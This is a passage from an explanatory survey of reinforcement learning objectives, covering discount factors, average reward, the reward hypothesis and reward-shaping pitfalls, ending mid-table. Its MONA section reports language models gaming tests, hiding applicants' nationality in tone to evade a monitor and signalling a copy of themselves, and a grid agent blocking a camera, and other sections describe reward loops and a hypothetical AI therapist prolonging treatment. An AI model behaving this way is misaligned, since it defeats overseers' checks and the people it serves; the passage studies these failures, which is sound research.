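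Samiei and colleagues measured total reward and reward per step, neither of which involves γ. The designer's goal therefore stayed the same, and only the γ that best achieved it changed. The size of that change is uncertain because 0.938 and 0.969 are adjacent values on a coarse grid. The agent's state also included only its position and orientation, not which items it had already collected. A short horizon may have helped partly because predictions far ahead are unreliable without that information.

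Some researchers have tried to make the algorithm learn γ. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a separate discount for each state. Adjusting the discounts just to reduce the error in the value predictions fails, because they can collapse to the same value in every state. This makes the predictions easier without giving the agent a useful horizon, so *AdaGamma* trains the discounts differently. Samiei and colleagues learn one set of Q-values for each discount factor and train a small network to weight them. Their method adapted well when they switched tasks, but in the four-room maze it favoured the best discount factors in only four runs.

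### Training on one total and judging by another

Zhang and Ross point out that researchers score agents by undiscounted performance on the great majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots, yet most successful algorithms maximise a discounted return in training. This practice is still common. In *XQCfD*, for example, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot hands and arms on 11 tasks with a reward only for success. Their objective is the expected discounted return with γ below 1, but they report success rates.

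A policy can have a higher expected discounted return than another but a lower success rate. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time but takes 200 steps, and another succeeds 60% of the time in 50 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, the slow policy has an expected discounted return of about 0.12 and the fast one about 0.36, so training would favour the fast policy.

A further mismatch lies in the code of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). If discounting starts at step 0, the rewards from step t onwards add up to γ^t G_t, where G_t is the return counted from step t. The gradient of J is therefore

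∇J = E[Σ γ^t G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

Most implementations keep the discounting inside G_t, or inside the critic's estimate of it, but leave out the factor γ^t for a practical reason. At γ = 0.99, the factor falls to 0.0066 by step 500, so an agent trained with it would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode.

Without the γ^t factor, the update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted J. Zhang and colleagues describe what it optimises instead as an open problem. They also built test environments in which the sign of the reward flips partway through an episode, so that late steps are a poor guide to early ones. The version with γ^t did better in these environments. A designer who picks γ to express how much delay matters may therefore be using code that does not maximise the intended objective.

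### When γ drops out of the ranking

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik et al., 2019) makes a more basic objection about continuing tasks. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists if policies are stored as tables with an entry for each state. But a neural network can't represent every policy, and of two that it can represent, each may have the higher value in some states. To rank them, one has to combine each policy's values into a single number, which means deciding how much each state counts.

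One natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. This is the policy's stationary distribution, d(s). If the current state is drawn from d, the next one also follows d, and so does every state after it. The expected reward is then the same on every step, and equals the policy's average reward per step, r̄. The average discounted value is

Σ d(s)V(s) = r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

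The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so changing γ rescales their scores but leaves their ranking by average reward unchanged.

To see this at the fork, suppose the agent returns there after every trip and the prize is now 6. The short route takes one step and earns 1. The long route takes four steps and earns 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, or 1.2 per step. (With the old prize of 5, the two would tie at 1 per step.) At γ = 0.8 the scores are:

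| Policy | Average reward per step | Discounted value at the fork | Discounted value averaged over the policy's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| always short | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| always long | 1.2 | 4.16 | 6 |

The short route has the higher discounted return from the fork, but the long route has the higher average over the states each policy visits, because an agent that always takes the long route spends three quarters of its time at stops nearer the prize. The last column is the average reward divided by 0.2, as the identity requires.

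Despite the identity, γ still affects which policy is best when the start distribution is fixed. J(π), as defined earlier, weights the states by p₀, which is the same for every policy. It gives each policy a single number, so maximising it is a well-defined optimisation problem. In this example, the long route has the higher J only when γ is above about 0.89.

Naik and colleagues reject this weighting for continuing tasks, because an agent that runs forever may never see its start state again, and its first steps deserve no special importance. This argument is convincing for a system that cools a data centre for years, but much less so for a robot that begins each attempt at a task from a similar position. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) raises a related concern about agents that never stop learning, since for any γ below 1 the weight γ^n on later rewards shrinks towards zero.

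Despite this identity, a standard algorithm can miss the policy with the best average reward if γ is too low. Q-learning, for example, compares discounted values separately in each state, so at γ = 0.8 it would learn to take the short route. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a critical discount factor, above which a policy that is optimal for the discounted return also maximises the average reward. But the critical value depends on the environment's dynamics, which the designer usually doesn't know, and learning tends to become unstable as γ approaches 1.

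### Maximising the average reward

The alternative that Naik and colleagues recommend is to maximise the average reward directly:

r̄(π) = lim (1/N) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1}], as N grows without limit

An algorithm for this objective still needs to compare states, and does so with a value function that sums each reward's difference from the average, r̄. The target for V(s) becomes r − r̄ + V(s′), with no γ. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning, the basic algorithm of this kind, which has the same structure as Q-learning but subtracts an estimate of r̄ from each reward. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts the average-reward objective because of Naik and colleagues' argument, and estimates r̄ with a running average.

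Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, to the average reward. TRPO's theoretical guarantee of improvement becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1, so they first had to replace it with one that depends on how quickly the agent can get from one state to another. Their version clearly outperformed the discounted one on the most difficult simulated robot tasks. In a small grid world, Adamczyk and colleagues found that as γ approached 1, the return of discounted learning rose to that of their average-reward method, but the computation that discounted learning needed grew in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

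Separating out the average also helps when almost every step has a non-zero reward, as in business problems where the reward is profit. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) compares a policy that earns 2, 0, 2, 0, … with one that earns 0, 2, 0, 2, …. At γ = 0.999, their discounted values are about 1,000.5 and 999.5. Both policies have an average reward of 1, which accounts for nearly all of each value because 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000. An error of 0.1% in the estimates is enough to hide the difference between them.

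But the average reward alone can't separate these two policies, since both earn 1 per step. Temporary behavior doesn't affect it, even if a robot does nothing for its first million steps, so it needs an additional rule to break such ties. It also can't rank policies in an episodic task that ends in a state with zero reward forever, because every policy then has an average of 0. To use it there, the designer has to restart the task after each episode, as in the looped version of the fork, and this can change which route is best.

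### How language-model training sets γ

In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is one response, which ends at a stop token or a length limit. The total reward is therefore finite without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that γ is commonly 1 for this reason, and that the reward is typically zero until the end of the response.

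*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives another reason, which is that discounting would penalise long responses relative to short ones. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 3,000 tokens would be worth about 0.05. A guess after 100 tokens that is right 10% of the time would be worth about 0.09, so training would favour guessing over careful reasoning. A designer who wants shorter answers can add a length penalty to the reward, where its size is easier to see.

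*TPPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, also uses γ = 1 in its main experiments. With this setting, if the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value of an unfinished response is the probability that its final answer will be correct. A token's credit is the change in that probability when the model adds the token.

With γ fixed at 1, another parameter, λ, can control the noise. PPO usually judges an action by a weighted sum of the critic's prediction errors from that step onwards, where the error l steps later has weight (γλ)^l. Setting λ below 1 reduces the influence of distant, noisy errors but makes PPO rely more on the critic's estimates. Unlike lowering γ, this does not change the objective, so a slow correct answer is still worth as much as a quick one. *TPPO* also sets λ to 1 in its main experiments.

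## Why the target is the long-run sum and not the next reward

With γ = 0, the discounted return is just the next reward. At the fork, an agent trained this way compares 1 for the short route with 0 for the long one and takes the short route. It would make the same choice whether the prize was 5 or 5 million, because the comparison includes only the next reward. Researchers call such an agent myopic, or greedy.

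An action brings a reward and also changes the state, which determines what rewards the agent can get afterwards. The next reward measures only the first effect. Suppose the can-collecting robot finds 2 cans in an average search, but a search on a low battery ends in a rescue 30% of the time, with a reward of −3. On a low battery, the expected next reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for searching and 0 for recharging. If these are the only options, a robot that maximizes only the next reward never recharges. At γ = 0.9, with the earlier figures for a high battery, its expected return from a low battery is 12.4, compared with 15.3 for a robot that recharges.

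An agent that looks several steps ahead can still choose badly if it ignores everything after a cut-off. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a chain of H + 1 states. In each state, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 and a patient action gives 0. Any greedy action triggers a penalty of M at the end, where M is larger than H + 1. An agent that adds up only the first H + 1 rewards will be greedy throughout. With ten states and a penalty of 100, it expects a return of 10 and gets −90, while a patient agent gets 0. The loss grows with M, which has no upper limit. Discounting with γ above 0 has no cut-off, so a large enough penalty would still change the agent's choice.

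### How Q-values make the choice one step long

A policy still has to choose one action at a time. It can do this using Q-values, which include each action's later consequences. A myopic agent picks the action with the highest average r, and an ordinary one picks the action with the highest average r + γV(s′). At the fork with γ = 0.9, the ordinary agent compares 2.916 with 1, while the myopic agent compares 0 with 1.

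Choosing greedily by Q-value also improves the policy. Let π be any policy, and let π′ be the policy that takes the action with the highest Q^π in every state. Then

V^π(s) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) = E[r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1})]

where the inequality holds because the best action is at least as good as the average one. The same inequality applies to V^π(s_{t+1}), then to the state after that, and so on. Each substitution replaces one more step of π with a step of π′ and never lowers the total. In the limit, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the right-hand side becomes V^{π′}(s). The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state. If it is no better in any state, V^π satisfies the equation for V* and the policy is already optimal.

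Q^π assumes that the agent keeps following π after its first action, so a bad choice later can make a good first action look bad. Suppose the agent could leave the long route at the first stop for a reward of 0.5, and its present policy always does. The long route then has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the fork, so the short route looks better. At the first stop, however, continuing has a Q-value of 3.24 and leaving has 0.5, so the first round of improvement corrects the choice there. Only the second round corrects the choice at the fork.

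### When the next reward is enough

A myopic agent does as well as a far-sighted one if its actions have no effect on later states. Such problems are called bandits, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the basic version, the agent repeatedly picks one of several machines, each with its own fixed distribution of payouts. In a contextual bandit, it also sees some information before each choice, as when a website picks an advertisement for each new visitor. In both cases

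Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a] + γK(s)

where K(s), the expected return from the next state, is the same for every action. The action with the highest next reward therefore also has the highest Q-value, whatever γ is.

This holds once the agent knows the average payouts. While it is still learning, each choice also brings information that could improve later ones. With a thousand plays to come, it can be worth trying an unfamiliar machine even if another looks slightly better so far.

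Whether a problem is a bandit can depend on what counts as an action. If a language model answers unrelated questions and each whole response counts as one action, no action affects the next question. In a conversation, though, a reply affects what the user says next. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on how far ahead to look when rewarding a reply. The training method restarts a simulated conversation at a given turn, continues it from the model's reply, and rewards the reply for its effect on the user's state. Looking two turns ahead worked best. A shorter horizon can miss delayed effects, while a longer one adds noise from later replies.

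### The price: credit assignment

When a reward comes late, the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to it. *GraphHCA* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, defines this credit assignment problem as attributing a final outcome to the individual decisions that produced it.

A rough calculation shows how delay makes this harder. Suppose an action raises the return by 0.1, and each step of the episode adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over T steps, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of √T. The difference between the average returns of N runs with the action and N runs without it has a typical error of √(2T/N). Reducing this error to 0.05 takes 8,000 runs of each kind for a 10-step episode and 800,000 for a 1,000-step episode. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports that a single reward at the end becomes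 sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, making credit assignment a central technical problem in training them.

Learning a value function by bootstrapping avoids much of this noise but introduces other errors. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied these errors in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. They chose four hard tasks for simulated robots, such as moving a set of cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a giant maze, and generated up to a billion steps of data for each, about a thousand times more than standard datasets contain. All four standard methods they tried failed completely on the hardest cube task. For the method they examined most closely, a network 35 times larger improved results on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

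To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the lock opens. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. In the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with the one-step version and 64 with the other. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew. Its estimates were consistent with one another but far from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end.

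Using many real rewards per update also greatly improved results on several of the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that sets subgoals and another that reaches them. SHARSA, which did both, was the only method to make substantial progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all. Nidadala and Guthi are too broad in counting multi-step updates among the methods at risk from their impossibility proofs, because Park and colleagues' updates add the estimated value of the state where the window ends. Their target is therefore still the long-run sum, whereas the greedy agent in the chain ignores all rewards after the cut-off.

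Discounting also makes the right action harder to identify far from a goal when the only reward is 1 for reaching it. If the goal is d steps away and a mistake costs one extra step, the right action is better by only γ^d − γ^{d+1} = γ^d(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this difference is about 0.009 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.00007 for one 500 steps away. To choose correctly, the agent needs value estimates with errors smaller than this difference.

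Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. They trained policies on recorded behaviour, using states that the recording reached later as goals. At test time, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave each policy a series of subgoals at a fixed, short distance. Policies that imitated the recordings did much worse when their training goals had been further away. The drop was smaller for reinforcement learning policies, and its size depended on the training objective. Zhou and colleagues argue that a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. For example, a robot can put three objects in their places in up to six orders, so it can't tell from the final arrangement which object to pick up first. During training, the policy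 therefore learns to rely less on its goal, even when the goal is near.

### When a goal is a sum of rewards

A long-run sum is a suitable target only if some sum of rewards expresses the goal. According to the reward hypothesis, one always does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. With A, B and C standing for such distributions, the preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

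- Completeness: for any A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing in the same alternative doesn't change a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
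- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, there is some probability p at which a p chance of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They hold exactly when there is a utility function u whose average ranks all the distributions correctly. These four are enough to define a reward for each step as the change in utility from that step. But that reward may depend on the whole history, which the agent would then have to remember. The fifth axiom ensures that the latest transition is enough to determine the reward.

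In terms of utilities, with t·A meaning "first t, then A", the fifth axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

This equation compares the strengths of two preferences, but it can also be written as indifference between two lotteries. Moving the negative terms across gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the weights into probabilities. With γ(t) = 0.5, for example, the designer must be indifferent between a 2/3 chance of t·A and otherwise B, and a 2/3 chance of t·B and otherwise A. With γ(t) = 1, A and B are equally likely, and the designer must not mind which one t delays.

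The main result now takes one line. Adding a constant to u changes no preference, so the empty history can have utility 0. Let B be the empty history and A a single history h, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the recursion for the discounted return, with a discount that may vary by transition, as in White's taxi example. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a reward function and a discount function of this form represent them. They also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, this is the usual discounted return. A value of 1 gives a plain sum, and a value of 0 ends an episode. The preferences determine γ(t), so a designer who accepts the axioms cannot choose it separately.

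The preferences determine the reward function only up to a positive scale factor. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and the preferences that the rewards express to its meaning.

### Goals that do not fit

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that reasonable preferences can rule out a fixed γ. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three paths, worth 100 (low), 0 (middle) and 50 (high). It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns plausible values to several routes that switch paths. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the switching routes would make the low path worth −30 and the middle one −20, so even their order is wrong. No other fixed γ below 1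 works. Pitis therefore lets the discount depend on the state and action, and even exceed 1 at times, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

The same paper does show that, for preferences satisfying Pitis's axioms, some reward function with a fixed γ gives the best policy its correct value in every state, although it may misjudge worse policies. If U* is the best achievable utility, that reward is U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]. To write it down, a designer would have to know U*, and so would already have solved the problem. An agent that is still learning also spends most of its time comparing policies that are not the best, which this reward may misjudge.

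Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward for any γ if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Suppose an agent moves between two states and must choose a different action in each, either 1 then 2 or 2 then 1. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions have the highest Q-value in both states. A policy that picks action 1 in both states is then optimal too, although the task forbids it. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in a similar way if the state includes only the agent's position. Including the agent's last direction in the state solves the problem. The two-state task violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom because the value of an action depends on what the agent does in the other state.

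These cases are not rare. In random environments with four states and three actions, nearly every setting tested produced some sets of acceptable policies with no matching reward. The share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. For a small environment with known transition probabilities, an algorithm can quickly find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Because J is linear in the reward, the requirement that acceptable policies beat the others becomes a list of linear inequalities. But the designer of a walking robot has neither the transition probabilities nor a list of acceptable policies. The paper also proves that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

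Strict safety rules violate continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. No probability of that outcome makes the designer indifferent between risking it and choosing a safe alternative, so no single number can express the preference. They prove that a pair of numbers can, if the agent compares safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Such an agent would give up any amount of reward to lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.99%. Few designers want a self-driving car to behave this way, since every trip carries some risk.

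Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most one parcel a day on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and breaks 1 parcel a day, and plan B makes 10 and breaks 2, so only A is acceptable. If the robot stays in the depot on half of all days, chosen at random, plan A averages 2.5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages a day, and plan B averages 5 and 1. Both plans now meet the limit, so B is better because it makes more deliveries. A designer can replace the limit with a penalty for each broken parcel, but the number of breakages then depends on the environment as well as the penalty.

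An aversion to risk causes similar trouble. In an example like one from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its score is the average total minus three times the variance of the total, it should choose the opposite of what it first got, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the current step can't produce this behaviour, but adding the first result to the state fixes that. Bowling and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. But the scoring rule also violates independence. It ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but ranks an even chance of 1 or 0 (which scores −0.25) below a certain 0. Someone who followed it would turn down a free lottery ticket, so the goal itself may be at fault. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk-sensitive tasks, multi-objective tasks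 and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to base.

Completeness raises a more philosophical doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some people consider values such as happiness and justice impossible to compare, and that it's hard to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A reward function forces a comparison anyway. One can reply that a self-driving car has to either brake or not, so it will trade comfort against time even if nobody has decided how, but this doesn't tell the designer how much comfort to give up to save time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan keep reward as one way of describing goals, and ask researchers to be aware of its restrictions and open to other ways. A reply to them, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary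 Light* (2025), accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the reward hypothesis wasn't designed to capture.

### Short-sighted training by choice

If the reward is wrong, an agent that is good at maximising its long-run sum will be good at exploiting the mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, focus on cases where the exploit takes several steps, none of which is enough on its own. An overseer may not recognise such a plan from any single action. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise

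r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

on each step, with no term for later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. It replaces γV(s′), which an ordinary algorithm learns from what actually happens. At the fork, the agent takes the long route only if its approval exceeds that of the short route by more than 1. An overseer who knows about the prize would give it that much. If the overseer doesn't know, the agent keeps taking the short route, even if it has found the prize by chance many times.

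Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests but none for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

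In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this probably didn't cause the hiding, because the model still hid the information in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

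The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box. Agents with a long optimization horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but a range of horizons still worked without hacking.

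The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, which rules out the easiest way of automating it, playing the episode forward to see how it ends. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, and the agent learned to pass hidden signals to the copy.

A MONA agent also misses plans that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would be unlikely to find such a move. The method doesn't prevent one-step hacks either. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A designer can make each step larger to fit more of a plan into one evaluation, but only if the overseer can still judge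 the step accurately. The evidence for MONA comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid, all built to make multi-step hacking possible. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

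## How rewards written step by step go wrong when they are summed

In a hard task with a sparse reward, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent can learn before it first succeeds. This is called reward shaping. Each added reward can look sensible by itself and still change which policy is best, because the agent maximises the sum of all the rewards.

### A bonus that the agent can collect again

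In the fork example with the original prize of 5, suppose the designer worries that the agent will give up on the long route before it discovers the prize, and adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step that ends at the second stop, the tile the agent reaches after its second move. Suppose also that the agent can stay where it is. Each step it spends standing on that tile then earns the bonus too, because the step ends there.

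Staying on the tile forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and going on is worth 4γ. At γ = 0.9 these values are 5 and 3.6, so the best policy is to walk to the tile and never leave. At γ = 0.8 they are 2.5 and 3.2, so the agent finishes. Staying for a while and then leaving is never the best plan, because its value is a weighted average of the other two values.

| γ | Staying for ever | Going on | Bonus above which staying is best |
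|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 3.96 | 0.04 |

The last column shows that a longer horizon makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 is enough to stop the agent from ever collecting a prize of 5.

With the bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the return from the fork is 4.5 for an agent that settles on the tile and 3.37 for one that finishes. A designer who watched only the reward during training would see it rise and might conclude that the agent was learning the task. Under the original reward, however, the agent on the tile earns 0, when it could have earned 1 by taking the short route.

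Forbidding the agent to stand still only partly fixes the problem, because the agent can step back to the first stop and come back again, collecting the bonus on every second step. At γ = 0.9 this loop is worth 2.37, which is less than going on, but at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 25.

The designer could also give the bonus only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus doesn't accumulate but can still change which trajectories have the higher return. At γ = 0.6, for example, the short route has a return of 1 and the long route has a return of 0.864. A single bonus of 0.5 on the tile adds 0.3 to the long route's return, which makes the long route better. The state also has to record whether the agent has already received the bonus, or the reward is no longer Markov.

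Researchers have known about such loops since at least 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name. Every move has a reward of −1, a move towards the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. One move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than it would get for reaching the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a similar case from 2016. An agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course,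 and it learned to circle through the same few targets without completing the lap.

### A constant added to every step

Designers often subtract a little from the reward on every step to hurry the agent, or add a little to keep it going. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change which policy is best. When episodes can end, the constant is added more times in longer ones, which can change the best policy, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the constant is the only reward, the agent should make the episode as long as possible when it is positive and as short as possible when it is negative.

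At the fork, the short route takes one step and the long route takes four. With γ = 0.9, adding c to the reward at every step makes the short route worth 1 + c and the long route worth 2.916 + 3.439c. A penalty of 1 per step reduces these values to 0 and −0.52, so the best policy switches to the short route, as it does for any penalty above about 0.79. Adding 0.5 per step instead favours longer routes. If the agent can wait at the third stop, waiting there forever is worth 5 and trying for the prize is worth 4.5, so the agent never finishes.

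A step penalty is most dangerous when failure also ends the episode. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and is 30 steps from a goal worth 10, with no discounting. Reaching the goal has a return of −20, while driving off a nearby ledge on the next step has a return of −1.

### Frequent small rewards and rare large ones

The occupancy form of J weights each reward by how often the policy collects it. A robot footballer that gets 10 for a goal and 0.1 for touching the ball can therefore earn more from touches than from goals, even though its designer may feel that goals count a hundred times as much. If the robot can touch the ball on every second step but score only once in 1,000 steps, touches earn 0.05 per step and goals earn 0.01. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use robot football as an example of this, along with a bicycle whose rewards for staying balanced add up to more than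 the reward for arriving. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

In these examples the designer rewards a means as if it were an end. Standing on the tile is useful only because the prize lies beyond it. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible result. Their environment has three states:

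- a common state with a reward of 0, from which an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε;
- an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
- a goal state with a large reward M, which leads straight back to the common state.

The objective is the average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 9.8. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, or 50, because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 50 per step. Moving on earns 1,000 but then costs about 100 steps in the common state, so the average is only about 10.3. The best policy under the new reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever. Its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get. The new reward has this effect whenever ε is below 1/19, however large M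 is.

The theorem covers mixtures of reward and value in general. Let V* be the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. Marklund and colleagues consider any reward function that, up to a positive scale factor and a constant, equals

(1 − β) × r + β × V*

where r is the true reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion. However small β is, there are values of M and ε for which the best policy under this mixture has a true average of −1.

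They prove this only for the three-state environment, and acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to fit the formula exactly. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can revisit a promising, unrewarding state at will. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained with a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

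The same mistake can occur when rewards are learned from people's choices. People often choose an option for what it will lead to, but a common learning method assumes they are judging only its immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps by their prospects, the method learns the value function and uses it as the reward. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to get patients to resist a compulsion for one minute, again and again, because human therapists do this early in a successful treatment. If the AI cured a patient, the patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

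### Thirty people and four numbers

People trained in reinforcement learning make these mistakes too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 of them design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld. Most were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They thought aloud as they worked, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. The ten with the best agents would receive a small bonus.

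The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls that block some moves. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry unless it ate on the last step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat.

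The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function consists of four numbers. Giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise reproduces the task metric exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from this reward. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. The first 12 participants worked with a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

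Booth and colleagues tested whether a submitted reward expressed the task by calculating the best policy under that reward and the participant's choice of γ. They counted the reward as valid if this policy scored as well on the task metric as the best policy for the plain reward. This test does not depend on how well any agent learned. In the easiest layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when food and water were as far apart as possible.

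Most participants (83%) had chosen their numbers by ranking the states from good to bad. Participant P25, for example, gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both, and reasoned that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
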